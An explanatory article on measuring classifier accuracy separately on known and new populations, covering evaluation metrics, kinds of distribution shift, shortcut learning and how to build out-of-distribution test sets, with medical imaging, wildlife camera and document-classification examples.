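# Testing a Classifier on Known and New Populations: Why Accuracy Is Reported Separately for Each

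## What a test score tells you, and about which population

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays that show pneumonia and those that do not. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, on data kept out of its training. That score measures accuracy only on cases from the source that supplied the data, and a classifier that scores well there can fail badly on X-rays from another hospital. The standard remedy is to test the same classifier on two sets of cases and report both scores. One set comes from the known population, the source of the training data, and the other from a new population, a source that contributed nothing to training. Machine learning papers usually call these settings in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD).

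### Labels, training data and the random split

Suppose Hospital A has 10,000 chest X-rays, and a radiologist has recorded whether each one shows pneumonia. The recorded answer is the image's label. Developers give 8,000 of the labeled images, called the training set, to a program that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

A high score on the training set means little. A program that stored every image and looked up its label would score perfectly there but would have no basis for classifying the next patient's image, as *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out. Developers therefore hold some data back for testing. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine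 learning depends. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual division into a training set, a validation set for monitoring progress during training, and a test set that developers use only after training has finished. Hospital A's developers might keep 1,000 images for each of the validation and test sets.

Researchers usually split a collection of X-rays into training and test sets at random, so the two sets differ only by chance. Both sets come from the same scanners and the same mix of patients, and the same radiologist labelled them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* lists ethnicity, time period and hospital among the characteristics that stay identical across such a split. The test score therefore holds "for subjects similar to those in the development sample", according to *Robust radiomics*, a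 review of methods that extract numerical features from medical scans.

### Accuracy and the scores behind it

Say that 100 of the 1,000 test images show pneumonia according to their labels, and that the classifier gives these answers:

| | Classifier answers "pneumonia" | Classifier answers "no pneumonia" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: pneumonia | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Label: no pneumonia | 90 | 810 | 900 |

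The classifier is right on 80 + 810 = 890 images, so its accuracy is 89% and its error, the share it gets wrong, is 11%. Its sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases it catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of pneumonia-free cases it clears, is 810 out of 900, or 90%.

Accuracy alone can make a classifier look better than it is. A program that answered "no pneumonia" to every image would be 90% accurate on this test set, one percentage point more than the classifier, but its sensitivity would be zero. Accuracy equals sensitivity times the share of positive cases plus specificity times the share of negative cases, which for the classifier is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.89.

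Most classifiers do not produce a yes or a no directly. They output a number, often between 0 and 1, and a threshold converts it: any output above the threshold counts as a positive. A common choice is 0.5, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, a paper on testing medical devices. Moving the threshold changes the counts although neither the classifier nor the images have changed:

| Threshold | Pneumonia caught | Pneumonia missed | False alarms | Correctly cleared | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
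|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 89.0% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 225 | 675 | 76.7% | 92% | 75% |

With the lower threshold, the classifier finds 12 more patients with pneumonia but also raises 135 more false alarms. Accuracy falls by 12 points, but a hospital might well prefer the lower threshold if it considers missed pneumonia worse than extra checks.

Researchers often want a score that does not depend on this choice. They plot sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold, join the points into a curve and measure the area under it, the AUC (also written AUROC). The area has a simpler meaning. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher output than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With three pneumonia images and four healthy ones, a reader can count it by hand. Each cell below records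 whether the pneumonia image got the higher output:

| | Healthy, output 0.7 | Healthy, output 0.3 | Healthy, output 0.2 | Healthy, output 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, output 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pneumonia, output 0.6 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Pneumonia, output 0.4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

The pneumonia image has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. On Hospital A's full test set, the same count would cover 90,000 pairs.

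A classifier's accuracy can differ widely from its sensitivity. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a clinical trial protocol, reports results for software that detects several findings on chest X-rays. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, accuracy was 0.81 but sensitivity was only 0.55, so the software missed nearly half of the cases. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, accuracy was lower, at 0.74, but sensitivity was 0.95 and the AUC was 0.92. A reader who compared only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the software was more reliable at detecting atelectasis than consolidation.

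### What the guarantee covers

Hospital A measured the classifier's accuracy as 89% on 1,000 images. It can use a theorem about averages to estimate the accuracy on all the patients it has not yet seen.

Statisticians describe a population by its joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each pair of an input X (here an image) and a label Y. The population error e is the probability that the classifier's answer differs from the label on a pair drawn from P. Nobody can observe e directly, but the test error can estimate it. If the n test cases are independent draws from P, and the developers fixed the classifier before looking at them, the test error is the average of n independent values, each 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Its expected value is e, and its standard deviation is √(e(1 − e)/n), which is at most √(0.25/n). Quadrupling the number of test cases halves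 this standard deviation.

Dive into Deep Learning uses this to calculate test-set sizes. In the worst case, 2,500 test cases give the estimate a standard deviation of 0.01, and 10,000 give about 95% confidence that it lies within 0.01 of the truth. These figures rely on a large-sample approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size, requires about 15,000 cases for 95% confidence that the estimate is not off by more than 0.01 in a given direction.

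This strong result applies to any fixed classifier, however complicated, and doesn't require understanding how the classifier works. Its conditions do need some care in practice. Several images of one patient are not independent draws. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) therefore kept only one exam per patient when they worked with a large set of mammograms. Reusing a test set is a subtler problem. When developers test one version, adjust it and test again on the same images, information about the test set influences the design, and Castro and colleagues warn that the reported performance can become unrealistic over time.

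A developer can meet all of these conditions and still learn nothing about the classifier's accuracy at Hospital B, because the only distribution in the theorem is Hospital A's P. If Hospital A tested 100,000 of its own X-rays instead of 1,000, it would know the classifier's accuracy there to within a fraction of a percentage point, but the accuracy at Hospital B would be as uncertain as before. Hospital A may itself become a new population if, two years later and with a new scanner, its X-rays come from a different distribution. Castro and colleagues say the assumption that performance on the development test set carries over to new clinical data is "often violated".

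### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the population a classifier was trained on and the one where it is tested or used. If P is the distribution at Hospital A and Q is the one at Hospital B, a shift means that P(X, Y) ≠ Q(X, Y). In this general form, the problem has no solution. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case of a classifier for cats and dogs that moves to a world with the same pictures but every label flipped. You could not detect the change from the pictures, and no method could prepare for it. Researchers therefore study restricted kinds of shift, in which one part of the distribution changes and another stays the same, and the textbooks describe three of these kinds.

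In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same: P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X), where the bar means "given". The same image would get the same label at either hospital, but Hospital B sees different images, perhaps because its patients are older. A classifier that had learned the correct answer for every possible image would be equally accurate at both. Real classifiers do better on the kinds of images that were plentiful in training than on those that were scarce. Suppose Hospital A's classifier is 92% accurate on patients under 65 and 77% accurate on older ones. Its overall accuracy at Hospital A, where 80% of patients are under 65, is 89%. If its accuracy within each age group stays the same, its overall accuracy at Hospital B, where only 30% are under 65, is 81.5%. If Hospital B also treats children, and the training set had none, these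 figures can't be used to calculate its accuracy on them.

Label shift changes how common each category is, while the cases within a category look the same: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). It is the natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Suppose pneumonia affects 1 in 100 patients at Hospital B, against 1 in 10 at Hospital A. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not change, because they depend only on how the classifier scores cases within each category. Accuracy rises slightly, to 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.9%, even though a much smaller share of the alarms are real. At Hospital A, 80 of every 170 alarms were real, about 47%. At Hospital B, 1,000 patients produce 8 real alarms and 99 false ones, so about 7% are real.

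Under concept shift, the same input can get a different label in the new population, so P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). If radiologists at Hospital A record pneumonia for any hazy patch but those at Hospital B require stronger signs, the same answer on the same image can be correct at one hospital and wrong at the other. Definitions also change over time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose official criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs, which changed who counted as a case.

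Chest X-rays provide evidence of concept shift. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) looked at images from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that other teams had later relabelled for the same diseases. Agreement with the original positive labels was generally poor, with an F1 score as low as 10% for pneumonia, where 100% is complete agreement. When Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on others, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) transferred well, but the results for "infiltration", a loose term for shadowing in the lung, were inverted between the NIH collection and another called PadChest. They conclude that the labels are more to blame than the images. This inference is partly indirect because it rests on how unevenly the findings transferred,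 but the disagreement over the relabelled images is hard to explain any other way.

### Real shifts mix the kinds

These formulas hold less well in hospitals. A clinic where pneumonia is rarer than at Hospital A probably also sees patients earlier in their illness, with fainter signs on the image, so P(X | Y) changes along with P(Y). A new scanner is also hard to classify. Roschewitz and colleagues call it covariate shift, while Butler and colleagues use different imaging equipment as their example of a fourth kind of shift, in which disease is equally common in both places but looks different on the image. The classification depends largely on whether a given image still indicates the same diagnosis. If healthy lungs on the new machine look like hazy lungs on the old one, the relation between image and label has changed as well. Butler and colleagues write that such joint shifts are "more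 common than not in healthcare".

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a skin-condition classifier trained on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states, then tested on held-out American cases and on 1,843 cases from Colombia. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the classifier's top three guesses. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on the American cases and by as much as 12.86 points on the Colombian cases. Statistical tests found that the Colombian patients were older, that some conditions were more or less frequent even among people of the same age and sex, and that the images differed even after allowing for condition, age and sex. The tests do not show how much each of these differences contributed to the larger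 accuracy gap.

### What makes a shift hidden

A hidden shift is a distribution shift that lowers performance but does not show in the reported score. The score itself may still be correct. Hospital A's 89%, for example, would come out roughly the same if someone repeated the test on fresh X-rays from Hospital A. But a manager at Hospital B may mistake that figure for the classifier's accuracy on Hospital B's patients, which nobody has tested.

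A random split cannot reveal that a classifier relies on a peculiarity of its training data, because the test data has the same peculiarity. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup, advised by some of the book's writers, that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had plenty of blood from patients but little from healthy older men, so it collected the healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, diet or hormone levels. These features are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the label only in that collection. A held-out test set from the same collection would have contained the same two groups, so the classifier would have scored almost perfectly on it too.

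Daily use may not reveal the problem either. Castro and colleagues point out that clinical data arrive without confirmed labels, so a hospital often cannot count the classifier's errors. It can monitor the classifier's outputs for changes instead, but this can miss most shifts. When Roschewitz and colleagues varied the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, a check on the outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes. When they varied the mix of scanners in batches of 250 mammogram exams, the same check detected 25% of the changes, while nearly all the methods that compared the images themselves detected at least 80%. These experiments measured only whether a method detected the shift, and some of the shifts may have reduced accuracy only slightly. Even comparing images cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the images are the same and only the right answers have changed. To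 detect that kind of shift, Hospital B has to label some of its own X-rays.

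## How a classifier passes in one population and fails in another

Classifiers learn shortcuts through ordinary training, which rewards any feature that correlates with the label in the training images, whether it is the shape of an animal or the grass behind it. Nothing in the procedure identifies the feature the developers intended the classifier to use.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. Counting white pixels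 would also have worked on the first test, since the moons were smaller than the stars, so that test could not have shown whether a network was using position, pixel count or shape.

Similar things can happen with real data. Geirhos and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scan. A filter for harmful prompts can likewise learn which dataset a prompt came from.

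### Two classifiers and one misleading test

Suppose developers want to distinguish two equally common kinds of object in photographs. In the known population, a marker in the background agrees with the label in 95% of cases. In the new population it agrees in 50%, which is no better than guessing. Classifier A uses only the marker, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while Classifier B uses the object itself and is right 90% of the time in both populations.

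| | Accuracy on the known population | Accuracy on the new population | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (marker) | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Classifier B (object) | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

Developers who test only on the known population will choose A, which leads there by 5 points, even though B is better by 40 points on the new population.

A larger test set from the known population doesn't help, just as it didn't with Hospital A's X-rays. The marker agrees with the label in 95% of the extra cases too, so the developers only become more certain that classifier A is ahead. A developer who suspected the marker could pick out the 5% of cases where it disagrees with the label and find that classifier A gets them all wrong, but the overall score gives developers no reason to check.

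A classifier with access to both the marker and the object may do no better. If the marker and the reading of the object err independently, then in the known population the marker is right and the reading wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The marker is therefore more likely to be right when they disagree, so the most accurate rule is to follow it every time. Training that fully maximised accuracy on the known population would turn this classifier into A.

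Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured this effect in six image networks that labelled photographs of faces as male or female. The researchers linked hair colour to gender in the training photographs and changed the link in the new test set. Average accuracy was 99.1% on the known population and 28.3% on the new one. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the networks were evidently still using hair colour. The network with the highest known score (99.8%) came second to last on the new population, and the one with the lowest (98.7%) came second, though the six known scores were too close together for their order to mean much. The researchers designed this shift to be severe, and few natural changes would be as drastic.

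### Wildlife cameras at seen and unseen sites

Natural changes can still double a classifier's error rate. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used photos from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take a photo when they sense heat or motion. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes from photo to photo.

The researchers used 57,868 images of 15 categories of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They randomly chose ten sites as the new population, nine for testing and one for checking progress during training. At the other ten, they trained almost entirely on images from even-numbered days and kept those from odd-numbered days for the known test. Alternating the days kept the seasons and vegetation alike in training and testing, and using one region kept the species the same. They trained the network on 13,553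 images and tested it on 15,827 from the known sites and 23,275 from the new ones.

| What the network saw | Error at known sites | Error at new sites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| The image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the gap in percentage points, which fits the idea that the network relied partly on the scenery. With cropped images, the error at new sites was still more than twice as high as at known ones. Differences in lighting and cameras may explain part of the remaining gap, since some cameras used infrared and others a white flash. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and colleagues think it probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. But each site had its own mix, so a network that could recognise a site could have narrowed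 down the likely animals. The study did not test whether the network did this.

To reach the same error rate, the network needed about 500 training examples of a species when tested at known sites and about 10,000 when tested at new ones. Adding more images from the same training sites helped little. Accuracy at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% when the researchers trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped images from each site. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, though the researchers expected a much larger number to narrow the gap between known and new sites.

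The size of the loss also depended on the task. Networks that only located the animal in the picture, without naming it, scored about 77% at known sites and 71% at new ones on a standard measure of detection. Using the most confident answer from a burst of frames raised both scores to about 85%.

The networks in this study date from 2018, but researchers still use the images. *WildIng* (2026), which presents a model for recognising wildlife in unfamiliar regions, pairs them with pictures from the African savanna to test this kind of transfer.

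### Why training prefers a shortcut to a perfect feature

In the constructed example, the object was an imperfect guide to the label, so the marker added information. A cow's shape is enough to identify it as a cow, yet networks still use the grass. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, the real feature always predicts the label, while the background takes one of two values and matches the label in most but not all training pictures. For linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, they proved that two properties of the training data can still lead the classifier to give weight to the background.

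One reason is geometric. Training that runs long enough tends towards the smallest weights that get every training case right by a fixed margin, say 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that larger training sets require larger weights, perhaps because they contain more difficult cases. Suppose most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier could use shape in every picture, which takes shape weights of size W_all. Or it could use the background for the typical pictures and shape only for the few cows on sand and camels on grass, which takes much smaller shape weights, of size W_min. Training moves towards the second solution because its weights are smaller overall.

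Let r be the ratio W_min/W_all, with the background coded as +1 or −1. According to the theorem, the weight on the background is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so moving a cow from grass to sand shifts the output by at least 1.2. That is enough to turn a correct classification with a margin of 1 into a mistake. If there are about as many unusual pictures as typical ones, r is close to 1 and the upper limit is close to zero, so the classifier hardly uses the background.

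The other property is statistical and arises because training proceeds in small steps. At the start, every picture affects the weights about equally. If the background agrees with the label in a share p of the pictures, the first steps increase the background's weight in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. At p = 0.95 that is 0.9, compared with 1 for a feature that always agrees. As the classifier gets more pictures right, the steps shrink, so the background's influence relative to the real feature falls very slowly, roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that influence requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 units to 1,000,000.

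To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made a training set with equal numbers of typical and unusual images, then copied the typical ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained nothing new and left the geometry unchanged, yet neural networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut. The experiments used handwritten digits and small pictures with artificial shortcuts, and the theorems cover only linear classifiers. Nagarajan and colleagues expect larger networks on harder tasks to fail in additional ways.

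Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixed target sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner, gave classifiers five labelled examples of each sound, and tested them on further recordings. With Qwen2-Audio, a model with 7 billion parameters, a standard method that compares each recording with the average of the examples was 94.7% accurate when the backgrounds matched and 85.0% when they changed. With the same model, a method that labels the test recordings jointly, using their similarity to one another, fell only from 98.2% to 96.7%. The model had evidently represented the target sounds well enough, and much of the failure came from the last step, in which the classifier turned that representation into an answer.

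### Failures that need no shortcut

Classifier B, which relies on the object itself, kept its 90% accuracy in the new population only because we assumed it would in the example. A classifier that has learned the right features can still fail if the new population contains things that training did not cover or if the labelling rules differ.

Wildlife classifiers can lose accuracy, sometimes catastrophically, when used in a new region. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute this to both new backgrounds and new species. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) therefore tests classifiers on a region with a different set of species. A classifier with no category for a species will get every picture of it wrong unless it can decline to answer. The outcome is less certain if the category exists but the training data lacked some of its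 subtypes, as when a "bird" category has covered only desert birds. Hu and colleagues tested a similar case with their face images. They trained networks only on people with blond or black hair and tested them on people with brown or grey hair, and average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. This 10-point drop was much smaller than the 71-point drop when they changed the link between hair colour and gender.

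Changes in equipment or file format can also lower accuracy, even when the objects and their labels stay the same. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every training image, whatever its label, and made it brighter in the test images to imitate a camera glitch. The accuracy of a standard image network fell by at least 27%. In another test, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no connection between tint and animal. When all the test pictures were green, accuracy fell by at least 20%. The researchers traced this second failure to an invisible correlation between the label and a small difference between two colour channels. A shortcut may therefore cause what looks like an equipment problem, and finding the cause of a given gap takes further tests.

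Under concept shift, the labelling rules change between populations, so a classifier can give wrong answers even when it has accurate information about every input. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps, a benefit whose eligibility rules vary by state. A classifier that had learned one state's rules exactly would make mistakes in another, even with better information about the households. To avoid those mistakes, it would need the other state's rules or labelled cases from there.

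### When a correlation is worth using

One can object that a classifier should use correlations because they are information. Most cows stand on grass, for example. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that in statistics, a "spurious" correlation is one that is not causal, meaning that changing one variable would not change the other. By that definition, many good predictors are spurious. For example, doctors are right to diagnose a disease from its symptoms, even though treating the symptoms may not cure it.

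The strongest evidence for the objection comes from Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They compared models that used every available feature with models that used only likely causes of the outcome, on 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several populations. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were more accurate on both the known and the new population, and their accuracy fell no more between the two than that of the models with only likely causes. The slides for a later version of the food-stamp paper, *When Shifts Happen*, show the same pattern. A model built from decision trees scored 81.2% on the known population and 69.9% on the new one with causal features alone, and 85.2% and 77.0% with all features. Reddy and colleagues' explanation is that some causes go unrecorded, and an extra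 feature can stand in for a missing cause even if it doesn't affect the outcome itself.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, accept the results but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. In three of the datasets, they found that many non-causal features had kept almost the same relation to the outcome in every population, while several supposedly causal ones had not. They then generated artificial data with one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all features did better when the non-causal features kept their relation to the outcome, but the model with only the causal feature did better when that relation reversed in the new population. They add that a small shift may not be enough to cancel the advantage of a non-causal feature. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in artificial data that causal features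 do better only after a strong shift.

So the objection is right about any correlation that also holds where the classifier will be used. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with skin cancer in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Some symptoms look different across skin tones, and others may not. A model that ignored all symptoms would be unaffected by these differences, but if one symptom stays the same, a model that includes it could predict better. A few labelled cases from the new population can help decide which model to use if the models differ enough in accuracy for a small sample to show it.

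In the constructed example, Classifier A is more accurate than Classifier B wherever the marker agrees with the label more than 90% of the time. Suppose the developers cannot test the new population and think that the marker will either hold at 95% or fail completely, at 50%. A would be 5 points more accurate than B if the marker holds and 40 points less accurate if it fails. A therefore has the higher expected accuracy only if they are more than about 89% sure that the marker will hold.

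## Choosing and building the new-population test set

The developers choosing between Classifier A and Classifier B had to guess whether the marker would hold in the new population, because they had no cases from it. A second test set lets developers measure instead of guess, provided that its cases really are new to the classifier. Mistakes in building the set can make the classifier look better or worse than it is.

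### From the intended use to a sealed set

Developers first need to decide where people will use the classifier. If Hospital A wants it only for its own future patients, the new population is Hospital A's patients in later years. If a company plans to sell it to other hospitals, the new population is patients at hospitals that supplied no training data. Next year's X-rays from Hospital A would be a good test for the first plan but would show little about how well the classifier works on images from Hospital B's scanners.

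The intended use determines the unit to hold out, such as a hospital, a camera site, a year, a website or an author. If the company has X-rays from five hospitals and splits the images at random, every hospital contributes to both training and testing, so the result is still a known-population score. To imitate a sale to a new hospital, the company has to set aside all the images from one hospital, as Beery and colleagues set aside whole camera sites.

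Developers then have to keep all data from that hospital out of development. They can't use its images to monitor training or set the threshold, its unlabelled images for pretraining, or its records of patients who also visited one of the other four hospitals.

The labelling rules should stay the same for both test sets, or the gap in accuracy will combine the classifier's mistakes with disagreements about the right answer. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. RVL-CDIP, the standard test collection for document classifiers, contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and resume. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. A team of students checked every page against them over about two years and found that roughly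 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

Larson and Leach also collected newer documents from other sources and labelled them by the same definitions, under which a handwritten letter counts as "handwritten" and not as "letter". LayoutLMv3, a model that reads both the text and the image of a page, was trained on the original labels and was 94.8% accurate on the known test set and 83.7% on the new one. When Larson and Leach corrected the training and known-test labels, it scored 97.5% on the known set and 97.2% on the new one. Most of the improvement on the new set came from its 176 handwritten pages, where accuracy had been between 16% and 31% and rose to 93%. Errors in the old labels had caused nearly all of the 11-point gap, which had looked like a failure on modern documents.

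The last step is to seal the set until the classifier, its threshold and its image processing are final. If developers change the classifier after seeing the result, they need data from another new source for the final test.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the classifier during development. If a patient has ten X-rays and a random split puts eight in training and two in the test set, the classifier may recognise the patient's pacemaker or an old fracture and repeat the label it learned. The usual precaution is to split by patient, which keeps all of a person's images on the same side. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) split a large collection of chest X-rays this way in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*.

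Near-duplicates are harder to find. Larson and Leach counted two pages as near-duplicates if they were scans of the same document or copies of the same form with different details filled in. They found that 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages had such a match in the training set. The share was 82% for product and test specifications, which follow standard templates, but 4% for handwritten pages. The true overall share is probably higher, because the search caught only 83% of the matches in a sample they had judged by hand.

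The models trained on RVL-CDIP were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on the test pages with no detected match than on the full test set. Larson and Leach also tested ten models that had never been trained on the collection, and for eight of them accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points between the two sets. The drop was therefore probably due mostly to the duplicates, not to the remaining pages being harder.

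Another random split would have scattered the duplicates across both sides again. Developers have to remove the matches or keep each group of matching pages on one side. Leakage into the known test set raises the known score and exaggerates the gap, while leakage into the new test set can hide it entirely.

### Five designs and their blind spots

Developers can obtain a new-population test set in several ways, which differ in what they can detect.

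| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One held-out source | A loss of accuracy at that source | Better or worse results at other sources |
| Leave-one-source-out rotation | Variation in accuracy between sources | Reliance on something that all the sources share |
| Split by date | Losses as patients, equipment and records change | Differences between places, and changes still to come |
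| Freshly collected set | Problems with kinds of cases that the old collection lacks | Problems with cases that the collectors could not find or left out |
| Artificial corruption | The effect of one chosen change, such as blur | Changes that nobody thought to simulate |

Accuracy on a single held-out source can depend heavily on which source it is. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained classifiers to diagnose faults in motors from vibration and sound. Their data covered four operating conditions, and they held out each in turn for testing and trained on the other three. With ordinary training, accuracy on the four conditions was 42.3%, 83.9%, 76.3% and 77.2%. A developer who had tested only on the first would have thought the method nearly useless, but might have put it into service after testing only on the second. A model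 trained on data from the first condition was 99.8% accurate there, so that condition was not difficult in itself.

This rotation gives a range of results and an average, here 69.9%. It is useful when there are too few sources to set one aside permanently. Developers who combine several datasets, for example to build filters for harmful prompts, call it leave-one-dataset-out. But four sources provide only four results, however many cases each contains, and if all four use the same brand of scanner, the rotation does not test the classifier on any other brand. Each round also tests a slightly different classifier, and none of these is the final one, which is usually trained on all the sources. If developers change the method after seeing the results, they need to test it on another source from outside the rotation.

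A split by date imitates what happens after a classifier goes into use. Zhou and colleagues trained models on medical records up to a given date and tested them on each later period. They compared the results with the usual random split, which mixes patients from all years. The random-split scores were mostly higher than those of any model a hospital could have had by that date, because the random split let models train on later records. None of 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health took time into account in its tests.

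A US cancer registry added fields describing the extent of the disease in 1988 and dropped them in 2003. Several models that predicted five-year survival became much less accurate around 2003. The ranking of the models could also change over time. For lung cancer, a small neural network had a slightly higher AUC than logistic regression, a simpler method, under the random split (0.898 against 0.894), but logistic regression did better once the models were about four years old. Results were fairly stable for intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays, though the intensive care and X-ray records gave dates only to within three years, which may have smoothed out some changes.

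Artificial corruption changes the inputs but keeps the cases and their labels. Dong and colleagues added wind noise to audio and blur to video, then measured how much accuracy fell. Because nothing else changed, the cause of the fall is clear, which is rarely true when testing at a new hospital. But success on one kind of change does not guarantee success on another. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP was relatively robust to natural differences between photo collections, but it did not keep this advantage on the benchmark's other robustness tests.

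### Familiar categories and inputs that have none

A newly collected test set can contain two different kinds of input that researchers often call out-of-distribution. Some inputs belong to a known category but differ from the training data, such as a 2024 invoice given to a classifier trained on old scans, for which "invoice" is still the correct label. Others, such as sheet music, fit none of RVL-CDIP's 16 categories, so the classifier should not assign them a label.

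Larson and Leach built two separate test sets. RVL-CDIP-N has 1,002 pages that belong to the known categories but come from DocumentCloud, a public document repository, and from web searches. Most date from after 2006 and began as digital files, whereas the original RVL-CDIP pages are older and almost all are scans of paper. RVL-CDIP-O has 2,915 pages that fit none of the categories, such as court filings and timetables. For both sets, they used only the first page of each document and converted it to the size and greyscale format of the originals, which removed some irrelevant differences.

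Accuracy is the natural score for RVL-CDIP-N. With the original labels, seven networks that saw only the page image scored between 88.7% and 92.8% on the known test set and between 61.4% and 71.2% on RVL-CDIP-N. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 5.7 points for two models that read only the text. The new pages do not seem to be inherently harder, since four general image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP were 36 to 41 points more accurate on them than on the old scans. Larson and Leach accepted only clear examples, so a real stream of modern documents would probably include more doubtful cases. They found enough clear examples for only 12 of the 16 categories.

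RVL-CDIP-O needs a different score, because every answer the classifier could give is wrong. Larson and Leach measured whether the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gave to any category, was lower on these pages than on pages with a right answer. They reported this as an AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Five image networks scored 0.84 to 0.89 when the pages with a right answer were the old scans, but only 0.60 to 0.66 when they were the modern pages of RVL-CDIP-N. Much of the higher score probably came from telling old scans from modern documents rather than from recognising unfamiliar categories. None of the 13 trained models did well enough for practical use. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of RVL-CDIP-N, even the best model accepted 59.5% of RVL-CDIP-O.

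A new-population test set is valid only if nothing in it belongs to a known category. Some researchers had tested RVL-CDIP classifiers on receipts and business cards, treating them as documents outside the label set, but RVL-CDIP's budget category includes receipts and its resume category includes business cards. Without published definitions of the categories, the researchers had no way of knowing this.

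The problem is worse in image recognition. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of 12 test sets that researchers used as "unknown" images for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 categories. An object from a known category appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species. The share was below 5% in only two of the 12 sets and at least 20% in the other ten. Some categories overlapped. For example, Places included hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet category. Other images had a known object in the background, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

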